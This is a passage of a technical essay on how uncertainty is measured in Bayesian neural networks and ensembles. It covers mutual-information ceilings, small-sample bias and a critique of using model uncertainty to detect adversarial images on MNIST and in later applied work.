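Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, prove that mutual information is at most the logarithm of the number of ensemble members or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. With five members, it can't exceed ln 5, or 1.609 nats, even with 1,000 classes, where the class limit is 6.908 nats. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, were limited to four members per ensemble on ImageNet, which caps mutual information at 1.386 nats, and used ten on CIFAR-10. The cap has little effect on their argument because they compare quantities within each dataset, but it would distort a comparison of raw values between the two.

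The number of draws and the confidence can be combined in one limit. For the predicted class, pₘₖ is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most ln(1/c), which is a tighter limit than ln M when c is above 1/M. On average, the predicted class carries a weight of c and the other classes 1 − c. This gives

I ≤ −c ln c + (1 − c) ln M

This ceiling is the lower of the two that depend on confidence whenever M is smaller than (K − 1)/(1 − c). With 100 draws and ten digit classes, this holds at every confidence above 0.91. With five draws, it holds at every confidence, although below 0.2 the simple limit ln 5 is lower still.

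| Confidence, ten classes | Ceiling, 5 draws | Ceiling, 100 draws | Ceiling, unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.078 |
| 0.95 | 0.129 | 0.279 | 0.308 |
| 0.9 | 0.256 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 0.5 | 1.151 | 1.792 | 1.792 |
| 0.1 | 1.609 | 2.303 | 2.303 |

Even these limits are sometimes too high. If all five members of an ensemble are completely certain, its confidence can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. For a confidence of 0.9, at least one member must be uncertain, and that member's entropy reduces the mutual information. The mutual information is then highest when four members are certain and the fifth splits its probability evenly between the predicted class and another, which gives 0.186 nats, not 0.256. The variation ratio is even more restricted. One dissenting vote out of five gives a ratio of 0.2, but above a confidence of 0.9 all five members must vote for the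 same class, so the ratio must be 0.

Christensen and colleagues map these gaps on a plot of expected entropy against mutual information. For M draws, the unreachable region lies where expected entropy is below (ln 2)/M, which is 0.139 nats for five draws and 0.007 for 100. They prove the exact boundary for two classes and conjecture it for more, with support from simulations. As a result, expected entropy must exceed mutual information for confident predictions. With two classes and five members, this holds at every confidence above about 0.93. So if most of the uncertainty on confident images appears to be data uncertainty, the small number of members may be part of the reason.

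Christensen and colleagues also trained networks of four sizes, from 4 million to 41 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, keeping three of the ten classes out of training as unknowns. The larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting the unknown classes, but their mutual information was lower and made up a smaller share of predictive entropy, about 20% for the largest. Adding ensemble members raised that share. They think the boundary explains part of the decline, because larger networks are more confident and more of their points fall in the corner where the boundary is lowest. A footprint closer to the horizontal axis therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse detector.

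### Why few draws make the estimate too low

Small samples bias the uncertainty estimate downward even at ordinary points, whereas a ceiling affects only extreme ones. The bias occurs because the formula compares the draws with their own average, which is closer to those draws than the true average is. Christensen and colleagues show that the expected underestimate equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sample average from the true average over all plausible weights.

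Input C of the earlier example shows the size of the effect. Half of the plausible weights give 0.99 to one class and half give 0.99 to the other, so the true mutual information is 0.637 nats. With two independent draws, the estimate is 0 if they agree and 0.637 if they disagree. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages 0.319. Five draws can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, giving estimates of 0, 0.453 and 0.618. Weighted by how often each split occurs, these average 0.528.

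Using few draws also biases the confidence, on the horizontal axis, but upwards. The three splits give confidences of 0.99, 0.794 and 0.598, which average 0.684, although the true confidence is 0.5. This happens because a small sample nearly always favours one class by chance, and the confidence is the probability of the favoured class. Using few draws therefore tends to move a point down and to the right, towards the corner where the clean digits are.

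Wimmer and colleagues checked this on real networks by recalculating the measures for every five-member subset of their ten-member ensembles and averaging the results. On CIFAR-10 with all the training images, mutual information fell 17%, from 0.0706 with ten members to 0.0585 with five, while expected entropy barely changed (0.0482 and 0.0480). The drop was larger for a Laplace approximation, which draws weights from a normal distribution around a single trained network. With only 1% of the MNIST training images, its mutual information fell 24%, from 0.766 to 0.583. Wimmer and colleagues consider their results robust to ensemble size, and the overall trends do hold. But differences of this size matter if someone sets an alarm threshold with ten members and then uses it with five.

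For the variance, multiplying by M/(M − 1) corrects the bias exactly on average, but mutual information has no such universal factor. Christensen and colleagues use the jackknife, which recalculates the measure M times, leaving out a different draw each time, and extrapolates from the change:

corrected I = M × (I from all draws) − (M − 1) × (average I with one draw left out)

For five draws from input C, the correction raises the average estimate from 0.528 to 0.659, slightly above the true 0.637. A single corrected value can also exceed the ceiling. The 3–2 split gives 0.741 nats, although two classes allow at most 0.693. Christensen and colleagues warn that their limits do not apply directly to corrected estimates, which estimate the value for the whole population of draws. The correction is best used to compare averages across ensembles of different sizes, and the ceilings are best applied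 to uncorrected points.

### Which confidence is on the horizontal axis

All of this assumes that confidence is calculated from the averaged probabilities, as Rawat and colleagues did. Someone could instead average each draw's top probability, whichever class it belongs to. This confidence can't be smaller than the first, and it doesn't reflect disagreement between draws about the class. For input C, every draw has a top probability of 0.99, so the point moves from 0.5 to 0.99 on the horizontal axis while its mutual information stays at 0.637. Input D moves from 0.892 to 0.99.

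The corner that was empty can now fill up. If every draw is certain, the new confidence is 1 and mutual information can still be anything up to ln K or ln M, whichever is smaller. The opposite corner closes instead. Call the new confidence c′. A draw with top probability t has an entropy of at least −ln t, so expected entropy is at least −ln c′. Predictive entropy is at most ln K, and subtracting gives

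I ≤ ln K + ln c′ = ln(K c′)

For ten classes, this ceiling is 0 at c′ = 0.1, 1.609 at 0.5 and 2.303 at 1. It rises with confidence, whereas the earlier one falls. For the same network and images, the top right corner can therefore be empty on a plot that uses the usual confidence and contain points on one that uses c′. Both plots are correct, but "confident and uncertain" means something different on each. On the plot that uses c′, it can describe an image whose draws each give high probability to a different digit, even though the image has low confidence by the usual definition.

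A third option is to take the confidence from one conventional network, for example the dropout network with dropout switched off, and the disagreement from separate draws. Neither value then places an arithmetic limit on the other, and the only upper limits are the overall maximum of each. A point at the top right would mean that the single network gives an answer with high confidence while its sampled versions disagree about that answer.

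A vertical-axis measure that averages or compares only top probabilities can also hide disagreement between draws. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) suggests the variance of the largest class probability across draws as a possible measure of epistemic uncertainty. This variance is 0 for each of inputs A, B, C and D, because all the draws for a given input have the same top probability. The measure detects differences in top probability, but it misses disagreement between draws that give the same top probability to different classes.

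### Comparing a point with its own ceiling

A point's height should be judged against the ceiling at its own confidence. For a ten-class classifier, a point at a confidence of 0.5 with a mutual information of 0.2 nats is four times as high on the plot as one at 0.99 with 0.05 nats. But the first point reaches only 11% of its ceiling of 1.792 nats, while the second reaches 64% of its ceiling of 0.078 nats, or 89% of the 0.056 nats possible with 100 draws. Most of the second point's small total uncertainty therefore comes from disagreement among the draws. Drawing the ceiling on the plot or using a logarithmic vertical axis makes this visible.

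Dividing each value by its ceiling puts every point between 0 and 1. This works reasonably well in the middle of the confidence range. Inputs C and D come out at 0.92 and 0.84, even though D's mutual information is less than half of C's. These high values are consistent with nearly all of the doubt about both inputs coming from disagreement.

Near c = 1, mutual information and its ceiling both approach 0, so dividing one by the other can magnify a difference too small to matter. The earlier approximation to mutual information, ½ Σₖ Vₖ/p̄ₖ, which Jain and Bates also reach for large training sets, divides each class's variance by its mean probability, so even tiny variances count for very unlikely classes. For the earlier draws at 0.97 and 0.99, the ratio to the two-class ceiling is 0.027. If the draws instead put the chance of error at one in a million and three in a million, mutual information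 is about 10,000 times smaller, but the ratio falls only to 0.009.

Sampling noise also grows as confidence approaches 1. Suppose 1% of the plausible weight settings assign probability 1 to a different digit, and the rest assign probability 1 to the predicted digit. A set of 100 draws has a 37% chance of including none of that 1%, which puts the point at a confidence of 1 with a ratio of 0/0. If the set includes exactly one, the confidence is 0.99 and the mutual information is 0.056, the most that 100 draws allow at that confidence. A single draw can therefore take the ratio from undefined to its maximum. Rounding adds to the noise because mutual information is a small difference between two entropies, and values just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart in the usual 32-bit arithmetic.

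Dividing by predictive entropy instead of the ceiling gives the share of total uncertainty that comes from disagreement. For two classes this ratio equals the one that uses the ceiling, and for ten classes it has the same weakness near certainty. Christensen and colleagues add that the ratio can still be biased even when its numerator and denominator are each corrected for small samples.

Comparing the undivided values within narrow ranges of confidence is safer, for example adversarial digits between 0.98 and 0.99 with clean digits in the same range. The ceiling still varies inside such a range, from 0.142 nats at 0.98 to 0.078 at 0.99, so the ranges have to get narrower towards 1. If a single score is needed, the ratio can be used below a confidence cutoff fixed in advance, and the points above it can be reported separately.

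## The 2017 uncertainty footprints: experiment, patterns and inference

Rawat and colleagues drew footprints for four Bayesian networks trained on MNIST. The networks were uncertain about digits that an attacker had altered, much as they were about digits with random noise added. Rawat and colleagues concluded that Bayesian networks could be considered for detecting adversarial examples. The observation is not enough to support that conclusion, because the perturbations were very large and the same point on a footprint can arise in different ways.

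### Four ways to get draws

Bayes by Backprop is variational inference in its plainest form. Every weight has its own normal distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and a sampled weight is μ + s·z, where z is a standard normal number. The sample changes smoothly with μ and s, so ordinary gradient descent can train both. It minimises

KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[ln P(labels | weights)]

where q is the distribution over weights. The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for departing from the prior. The second penalises a poor fit to the training labels.

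Probabilistic backpropagation also gives each weight an independent normal distribution, but it samples from these distributions only after training, when the draws are needed. During training, it uses formulas to pass means and variances through the layers, then adjusts the weights' means and variances using the gradient of the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

The variational matrix Gaussian method treats all the weights of a layer as one matrix, with one covariance for its rows and another for its columns. This allows weights in the same layer to vary together while keeping the number of covariance entries manageable. Between two layers of 400 units there are 160,000 weights, and a full covariance matrix for them would have about 12.8 billion distinct entries. The row and column covariance matrices together have 160,400. The fourth method is dropout, left on at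 test time.

The four networks differed in architecture and pixel preprocessing. If one network's footprint sits higher than another's, the cause may be the approximation to the posterior, the layers or the scaling. Scaling can also change the effective size of a perturbation. A common recipe for MNIST subtracts the average brightness, 0.1307, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.3081, so a step of 0.5 in the image becomes a step of 1.62 at the network's input. Any repeat of the comparison should perturb the image before preprocessing it.

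### The procedure

The experiment has six steps:

1. Train the four Bayesian networks on MNIST.
2. Train a separate network and use its gradients to make FGSM versions of the test digits, with ε = 0.5.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the pixels of the clean test digits.
4. Generate the three sets of pure noise: uniform, pixel-wise Gaussian, and multivariate Gaussian, which also copies the correlations between pixels.
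5. Run every image through each Bayesian network 100 times, sampling new weights each time, and average the class probabilities.
6. Plot the largest average probability against mutual information, predictive entropy or the variation ratio, with a separate plot for each network and set of images.

Step 2 makes this a black-box attack, because the attacker never uses the weights of the network under test and relies on adversarial examples made for another network to fool it too. Rawat and colleagues also ran white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the network under test, but the adversarial images in the footprints come from the black-box attack.

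### Where the points fell

Clean digits clustered in the corner of high confidence and low uncertainty. Adversarial digits and digits with Gaussian noise spread away from that corner, with similar footprints. Uniform noise got low confidence and high uncertainty, as images without a digit should, but the networks were unexpectedly confident on pixel-wise and multivariate Gaussian noise.

Rawat and colleagues describe networks as "confident in class prediction" and yet uncertain, but the confidence on a single image limits how uncertain the network can be about it. With 100 draws, mutual information can reach only about 2% of its scale at a confidence of 0.99, and about a quarter at 0.9. It can pass half of the scale only when confidence falls to around 0.7. So the description can hold if "confident" means something like 0.7, which is well above the 0.1 of a random guess but far below the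 usual confidence on a clean digit.

A cloud of images can also have fairly high average confidence and substantial average uncertainty when no single image in it has both. Suppose half the images have a confidence of 0.99 and a mutual information of 0.01, and the other half have 0.4 and 1.2. The averages are 0.695 and 0.605, but a detector would miss the confident half unless a mutual information of 0.01 is unusually high for a confidence of 0.99.

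### The argument from the footprints

The inference starts from the premise that plausible versions of a network disagree about images far from the training data. Adversarial digits have footprints similar to those of noisy digits, which are far from the training data. The conclusion is that adversarial digits must also be far from it, at least for these networks, and that the disagreement can be used to detect them.

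Each of these steps can fail separately.

### Does distance from the data cause disagreement?

In some Bayesian models, training points narrow the range of possible functions only in their own neighbourhood, so the range stays wide everywhere else. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) illustrates such a case, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this behaviour. The prior determines how a label for one image constrains the answer for another, and a neural network's prior over functions depends on its architecture as well as its prior over weights.

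Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, tested the assumption without relying on approximations, starting with infinitely wide networks, for which Bayesian inference can be exact. Common architectures gave uncertainties that did not reflect the process that generated the data. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gave consistent results. Smith and Gal had blamed the holes in dropout uncertainty mainly on poor draws. If Henning and colleagues are right, better draws alone won't ensure that disagreement rises with distance from the training data.

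The 2017 experiment already contains a counterexample, namely the Gaussian noise on which the networks were confident. Some of that confidence is less mysterious than it looks. Write μ for the average training image and Σ for the matrix of variances and covariances of its pixels. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b from an image x, where w holds the unit's weights. Over the training digits this sum has

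mean = w·μ + b, variance = wᵀΣw

Multivariate Gaussian noise has the same μ and Σ as the digits by construction, so before any clipping of the pixels, the weighted sum into each first-layer unit has the same mean and variance on the noise as on the digits, for every draw of the weights. The noise differs from handwriting only in finer structure, such as the connected strokes that ink forms. The network's draws can disagree only if it responds to that structure, and apparently they often didn't disagree.

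Uniform noise is easy to distinguish from digits by comparison. Its average brightness is 0.5, nearly four times the 0.13 of a digit. A network could respond to that difference without detecting whether an image looks like handwriting.

### Pixels that are always blank

A better account of which images cause disagreement comes from Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Pixels in the corners of MNIST images are always black, meaning that their value is 0. The first-layer weights attached to such a pixel get multiplied by 0 for every training image, so the training labels carry no information about them. If the prior treats the weight as independent of the others, then its posterior is simply the prior:

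P(w | data) = P(w)

The weight is therefore a random number in each draw, which does no harm while the pixel stays black. When the pixel is lit, the network multiplies its brightness by that number, so each draw adds a different amount to what the network passes on. In a conventionally trained network, a penalty on large weights pushes the useless weight towards 0, so the pixel has little effect even when lit.

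Izmailov and colleagues extend the result from black pixels to any linear dependency among the inputs, meaning any weighted combination of pixels that has the same value in every training image. In their tests with small convolutional networks on MNIST, brightening the images or adding fog lowered one Bayesian network's accuracy to that of random guessing, while an ensemble of ten conventional networks stayed above 90%.

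This mechanism fits the 2017 footprints rather well. Uniform noise brightens the border pixels, and the uncertainty is high. Multivariate Gaussian noise leaves them dark, because a pixel with a mean and variance of 0 in the training set also has a mean and variance of 0 in the noise. The networks are confident on this noise. The same holds for pixel-wise noise if each pixel has its own mean and variance.

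FGSM and Gaussian noise brighten the border of real digit images by nearly the same amount. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient at a corner pixel produces a full step of 0.5. If the separate network is fully connected, its weights at those pixels were also left untrained, so the gradient signs there, and therefore the adversarial perturbation, are close to random. About half of the border pixels then rise to 0.5, and clipping keeps the rest at 0. This gives the border a root-mean-square brightness of 0.354, compared with 0.339 for clipped Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.

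Nobody has shown that this happened in the four networks of 2017, and it may not have. Izmailov and colleagues obtained their results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and they explain that many approximate methods avoid the problem. Bayes by Backprop should not avoid it entirely. If a weight has no effect on the fit to the training labels, the training objective depends on it only through the divergence from the prior, which is smallest when the weight's distribution equals the prior. Dropout with a penalty on large weights should behave more like conventional training. Comparing the footprints can't settle this, because the architectures differ between methods.

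An easy, direct test would be to perturb only the pixels that carry ink in some training images, leave the rest black, and redraw the footprints. If much of the uncertainty disappears, that part came from the border rather than from the attack.

### What a perturbation of 0.5 does to a digit

The usual budget ε for attacks on MNIST is 0.3. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to either 0 or 1, so at ε = 0.3 a blank pixel can't rise above about 0.3 and an ink pixel can't fall below about 0.7. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would restore the digit. At ε = 0.5 rounding fails, because both kinds of pixel can end up at 0.5.

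The budget is therefore large enough to turn any digit uniformly grey, but FGSM moves each pixel by 0.5 in the direction its gradient indicates. After clipping, each pixel, whether blank or ink, is either unchanged or mid-grey. If the directions were random, about half of the digit's pixels would be unchanged and a person could probably still read it. But adversarial examples are alarming because the alteration is slight, and turning hundreds of pixels grey is a large change.

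Another measure of a perturbation's size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Before clipping, this is 0.5 × √784 = 14 for FGSM, provided that every pixel has a non-zero gradient, and about 14 for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. Clipping shortens these to roughly 9.9 and 9.5 respectively, if the signs are balanced and every pixel is either 0 or 1. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who test defences, reports that the median distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9. Both perturbations therefore typically move a digit further than the distance to some real image of another digit. At ε = 0.3, the FGSM length is 8.4 before clipping.

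So the adversarial and noisy images were both far from their originals, and nearly equally far. That alone might make their footprints somewhat similar.

Perturbations of equal length can have very different effects, however. In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used, with 784 weights of size m, FGSM at 0.5 shifts the score by 392m, while Gaussian noise typically shifts it by 14m. A transferred attack loses some of this advantage because the target's weights differ from those of the network that the attacker used. If the two sets of weights agree in sign at only 60% of the pixels, the harmful steps outnumber the helpful ones by 20% of the total, and the shift is 78m, still more than five times the effect of noise. A working attack of this size should therefore do far more damage than noise.

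The 2019 checklist recommends this comparison as a test of the attack. Researchers should check that random noise of the same size causes fewer errors than the attack does. If the two have similar effects, researchers should suspect the attack first. It may have transferred poorly, or the budget may be so large that any perturbation makes the classifier fail. Repeating the footprints at ε and σ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would help to tell these cases apart, since the effects of a good attack should differ more from those of noise as the perturbations shrink.

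### Attacks and noise of the same length

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, made a closer comparison a few months before the footprints appeared. They trained a dropout network on MNIST, took test digits that it classified correctly, and attacked them in several ways. For each attack, they also made a noisy copy of every digit. For the attacks in the table below, the noise was Gaussian, scaled so that its average length matched that of the attack's changes to the digits. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the class probabilities over 50 dropout passes, averaged over the classes.

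One of the attacks was the basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps and is nearly identical to PGD. The experiment used two versions, one that stops as soon as the network makes an error and one that continues for a fixed number of steps, well past that point.

| Attack on MNIST | Average length | Accuracy under attack | More uncertain than the clean original | More uncertain than the noisy twin |
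|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.22 | 5.87% | 92.2% | 79.5% |
| Iterative, stops at the first error | 2.62 | 0% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Iterative, continues past it | 5.37 | 0% | 60.7% | 35.6% |

If attacks and noise affected uncertainty in the same way, the last column would be near 50%. It is well above 50% for FGSM and for the attack that stops early, and below 50% for the attack that continues. Noise also barely reduced accuracy. The network correctly classified 97.2% of the noisy digits, compared with 98.7% of the clean digits and 5.87% of those altered by FGSM.

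These perturbations are smaller than those in the footprints, so the two results don't contradict each other outright. Attacks and noise may well look alike at a perturbation size of 0.5 and differ at moderate sizes. If so, the resemblance holds only for very large perturbations and can't support a general claim about how Bayesian networks respond to adversarial examples. Feinman and colleagues also compared each attacked digit with a noisy version of the same digit. Two clouds of points can overlap almost completely even if nearly every attacked image has higher uncertainty than its noisy version, because uncertainty may vary more between digits than within each pair.

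### From uncertainty back to distance

Even if distance did cause disagreement and the footprints did match, the conclusion would follow only if nothing else caused disagreement on the scale seen here.

In the iterative attacks, more distance from the original image went together with less uncertainty. The version that continues past the first error moves the digit about twice as far as the version that stops there (5.37 against 2.62), yet it is much less likely to raise the uncertainty above that of the clean digit. On CIFAR-10, continuing past the first error increased the average distance from 0.48 to 2.14 and reduced the share of attacked images with higher uncertainty than their originals from 83.4% to 4.0%.

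A simpler explanation is that the boundary between classes matters more than distance. Where two classes are nearly tied, small differences in the logits between draws produce large differences in the probabilities. An attack that stops at the first error leaves the image close to the boundary, and the draws disagree because each places the boundary in a slightly different position. If the attack continues, it pushes the image across the boundary for nearly every draw, so the draws agree on the wrong class. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) report in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when the output is wrong.

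You can't tell from a footprint which of these causes produced it, because quite different sets of draws can give the same point. Suppose there are two images, with 100 draws for each. On the first image, 60 draws give a 4 probability 1 and the other 40 give a 9 probability 1. On the second, 60 draws again give a 4 probability 1, but each of the other 40 spreads its probability evenly over the nine remaining digits. Both images have a confidence of 0.6 and a variation ratio of 0.4. The first has a predictive entropy of 0.673 nats and an expected entropy of 0, so its mutual information is 0.673 nats. The second has a predictive entropy of 1.552 nats and an expected entropy of 0.879 nats, so its mutual information is also 0.673 nats.

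The first pattern is what one would expect near a boundary between two digits. The second looks more like the result of an image that many versions of the network can't identify at all. Predictive entropy separates the two patterns, and so does the summed variance (0.480 against 0.267). Rawat and colleagues also computed predictive entropy, so their draws could have supported a finer comparison than the resemblance between two clouds of points.

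The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion. Its Bayesian networks became uncertain under one transferred, one-step attack with a very large perturbation budget. That is a reason to test model uncertainty as a detector, which is roughly what "can be considered" means, but it doesn't show that adversarial examples in general lie where the networks lack data.

### Radar targets and landmines

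Later applied work has often adopted the stronger reading. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), which concerns automatic target recognition in radar images, computes mutual information from a Bayesian network and uses it to decide whether an input is adversarial or benign. Mutual information is also the quantity on the vertical axis of the footprints.

Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, repeated nearly every element of the 2017 design, with clean, noisy and adversarial images and 100 dropout passes. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, to classify pictures as grenades, landmines, projectiles or rockets. Their simulated dataset has 5,952 images, including 248 for testing. They report that attacks significantly raised the model's uncertainty and that this uncertainty signals unreliable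 predictions under attack.

The evidence for this is one image, which had an uncertainty of 0.222 when clean. Three FGSM versions scored 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 as ε rose from 0.001 to 0.05, and two PGD versions scored 2.454 and 5.614. The network misclassified all five attacked versions. There is no count of how many of the other 247 test images behave the same way.

The comparison with noise doesn't support the case either. Lekhak and colleagues show five noisy images, taken from the training set because the test set has none. The network classified all five correctly, but one had an uncertainty of 0.839, higher than that of any FGSM version. A threshold low enough to catch even the strongest FGSM version would also flag this correct prediction.

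There is a further difficulty with the numbers. Lekhak and colleagues define uncertainty as the variance of the network's output over the passes. For the probabilities of four classes, the variances can add up to at most 0.75, and the values for the noisy image and both PGD versions are above that. The outputs were probably logits. If so, the measure has a different meaning from the vertical axis of a footprint. The only dropout layer comes just before the final layer and switches off a tenth of the units, which gives each logit a variance of

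(0.1 / 0.9) × Σᵢ wᵢ²hᵢ²

where hᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢ its weight. The variance grows with the square of the activations. The rise from 0.222 to 5.614 is a factor of 25, and it would take only activations five times as large. PGD tends to produce large activations, because it keeps driving up the loss, usually by raising the logit of a wrong class. If that class led by 15 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4, then even a draw three standard deviations below the average would give it a probability above 0.999. The draws would agree on the wrong answer while the reported uncertainty was at its highest.

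Lekhak and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and accept that the trend may not hold for every attack. A fair test would need little more than the data they already have. It would involve attacking all 248 test images, adding noise of equal length to the same images, and plotting the variance of the probabilities against confidence.

Some recent detectors report uncertainty without relying on disagreement between draws. In *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026), the uncertainty comes from a second classifier. The system flips, blurs and otherwise alters each image, records how much the first classifier's answers change, and passes those measurements to the second, which returns a category and an uncertainty. Boughdiri and colleagues report an AUROC of 92.1% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, for sorting images into clean ones and five types of attack. One component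 of the system trains on labelled examples of those same types. In 2017, by contrast, the hope was that plausible versions of an ordinary digit classifier would disagree about an attack that was absent from their training data.

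## Turning the plot into a test of reliability

A detector built on model uncertainty has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and a footprint doesn't show which are which. If we rename the outputs of a 99% accurate digit classifier so that it reports every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 becoming 0, its accuracy falls to 1% or less. But confidence and all four measures of uncertainty depend on the sizes of the probabilities, not the names of the classes, so every point in the footprint stays where it was, and we need the true labels to tell the two classifiers apart.

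### Marking the errors

Rawat and colleagues plotted each image as a point and overlaid the density of the points. They don't describe marking which predictions were right or wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes 100 errors on 10,000 clean digits, and a density plot would almost certainly hide them.

Suppose the plot divides the plane into cells and colours each by the number of images in it. One cell in the corner of high confidence holds 9,000 images, including 20 errors. The other 1,000 images, including 80 errors, are spread over 100 cells with ten in each. The error rate is 0.2% in the corner and 36 times higher, at 8%, elsewhere. On a linear scale of 256 colours from 0 to 9,000, each colour covers about 35 images. A cell with ten images therefore gets the same colour as an empty cell, and only the corner is visible. Colouring by the logarithm of the count would make the sparse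 cells visible, but the plot still wouldn't distinguish errors from correct classifications.

A plain scatter plot has the opposite problem, overplotting. Rare points are visible, but markers in a crowded area cover each other. Transparency helps only a little. If each marker has an opacity of 0.1, then k overlapping markers have a combined opacity of 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which reaches 99% at 44 markers, so a spot with 44 images looks almost the same as one with 9,000. The drawing order also matters, because errors drawn first are hidden under the correct predictions, while 20 errors drawn last can seem to fill a corner where 99.8% of the predictions are right.

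It is safer to plot the errors and the correct predictions in separate panels, side by side, and to print the number of images in each. If the plot has to be thinned, only correct predictions should be dropped, because a random tenth of all the images would include only about ten of the 100 errors.

Separate panels need a common colour scale. Plotting software often gives the brightest colour to the densest cell of each panel. If that cell holds 9,000 images in the clean panel and 200 in the adversarial panel, the same colour represents counts that differ by a factor of 45. A shared logarithmic scale that shows the fraction of each panel's images in each cell avoids this.

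Another option is to colour each cell by its error rate. This answers the user's question most directly, but most cells hold few images. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) notes that accuracy varies a lot by chance in bins with few samples, and the same is true of these cells. One error among ten images is a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 45%. The map should therefore leave a cell blank if it holds fewer than some minimum number of images.

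"Error" also needs a definition for each kind of input. Any answer a digit classifier gives for pure noise or a photograph of a shoe is wrong. On adversarial images, some attacks fail and the classifier still gives the right digit, while some clean images are misclassified. A detector can therefore be good at finding attacked images but useless for finding misclassified ones, or the reverse.

### Reliability diagrams and data maps

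Two other plots look similar to a footprint and do use the true labels.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy (vertical axis) against confidence (horizontal axis), with one point for each bin used to compute the expected calibration error. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal. Guo and colleagues credit the diagram to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) and to Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) traces it to Murphy and Winkler (1977).

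The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each point represents, so Guo and colleagues print a histogram of the confidences above theirs. The diagram's shape also depends on where the bins begin and end. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, replace hand-picked bins with a procedure that assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. It sorts the predictions by confidence, scores each as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and pools neighbours, averaging their scores, whenever a higher score comes before a lower one. Five predictions with scores 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, ½, ½, 1, 1.

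The diagram clearly shows when a classifier is too confident overall, as Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network is. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports that some later families of networks are both accurate and well calibrated. But the diagram doesn't show model uncertainty, so images with the same confidence fall into the same bin whether or not the draws agree on them.

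The data map is easier to confuse with a footprint, because its axes have nearly the same names. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced it as a way to inspect training data. They trained a language model once and recorded, after each of E passes through the data (epochs), the probability pₑ that it gave to the true label of each training example. An example's position on the map is the mean and the standard deviation of those probabilities:

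μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ and s = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)²]

They plot μ, which they call "confidence", on the vertical axis and s, which they call "variability", on the horizontal axis. Each point's colour and shape show how often the model labelled that example correctly.

Plotting the probability of the true class instead of the predicted class matters most for errors. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the wrong one of two labels at every epoch. On the data map, the example has a μ of 0.02 and no variability, which puts it at the bottom left, far from the easy examples. On a footprint, if all the model's draws give that same answer, the example has a confidence of 0.98 and no model uncertainty, so it lies among the correct predictions. The data map can reveal confident errors, but only for examples that are already labelled.

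The two spreads also differ. If a model gives the true label probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99 over five epochs, the variability is 0.30, yet the model has learned the example and may no longer be uncertain about it. Swayamdipta and colleagues write that variability "captures exactly the uncertainty of the model". That claim is too strong, because variability also measures how late in training the model learned an example.

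A data map has a ceiling, as a footprint does. A probability is never smaller than its square, so the variance is at most μ − μ², and the standard deviation s is at most √(μ(1 − μ)). This limit is 0.5 when μ is 0.5, and falls to 0 when μ is 0 or 1. Swayamdipta and colleagues observe that their points follow a bell-shaped curve, and the limit partly explains that shape.

The mean (μ) was much better than the spread (s) for finding bad labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences, and retrained the model. A linear classifier that used only μ identified the flipped labels perfectly on a balanced test set. One that used only s reached an F1 score of 70%, where F1 combines the share of flagged labels that are bad with the share of bad labels found. They then applied the μ classifier to SNLI, a collection of about 500,000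 sentence pairs, and it flagged some 15,000. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample by hand and judged 76% of the flagged pairs mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. This method can't be used with a footprint, because calculating μ requires the label that a deployed classifier has to predict.

### From a place on the plot to a probability

A panel of adversarial images shows where such images tend to fall on the plane. A user instead needs to know how likely an image at a given point is to be bad, which depends on how common bad images are.

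Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of 10,000 incoming images. A detector flags 80% of the altered images and 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

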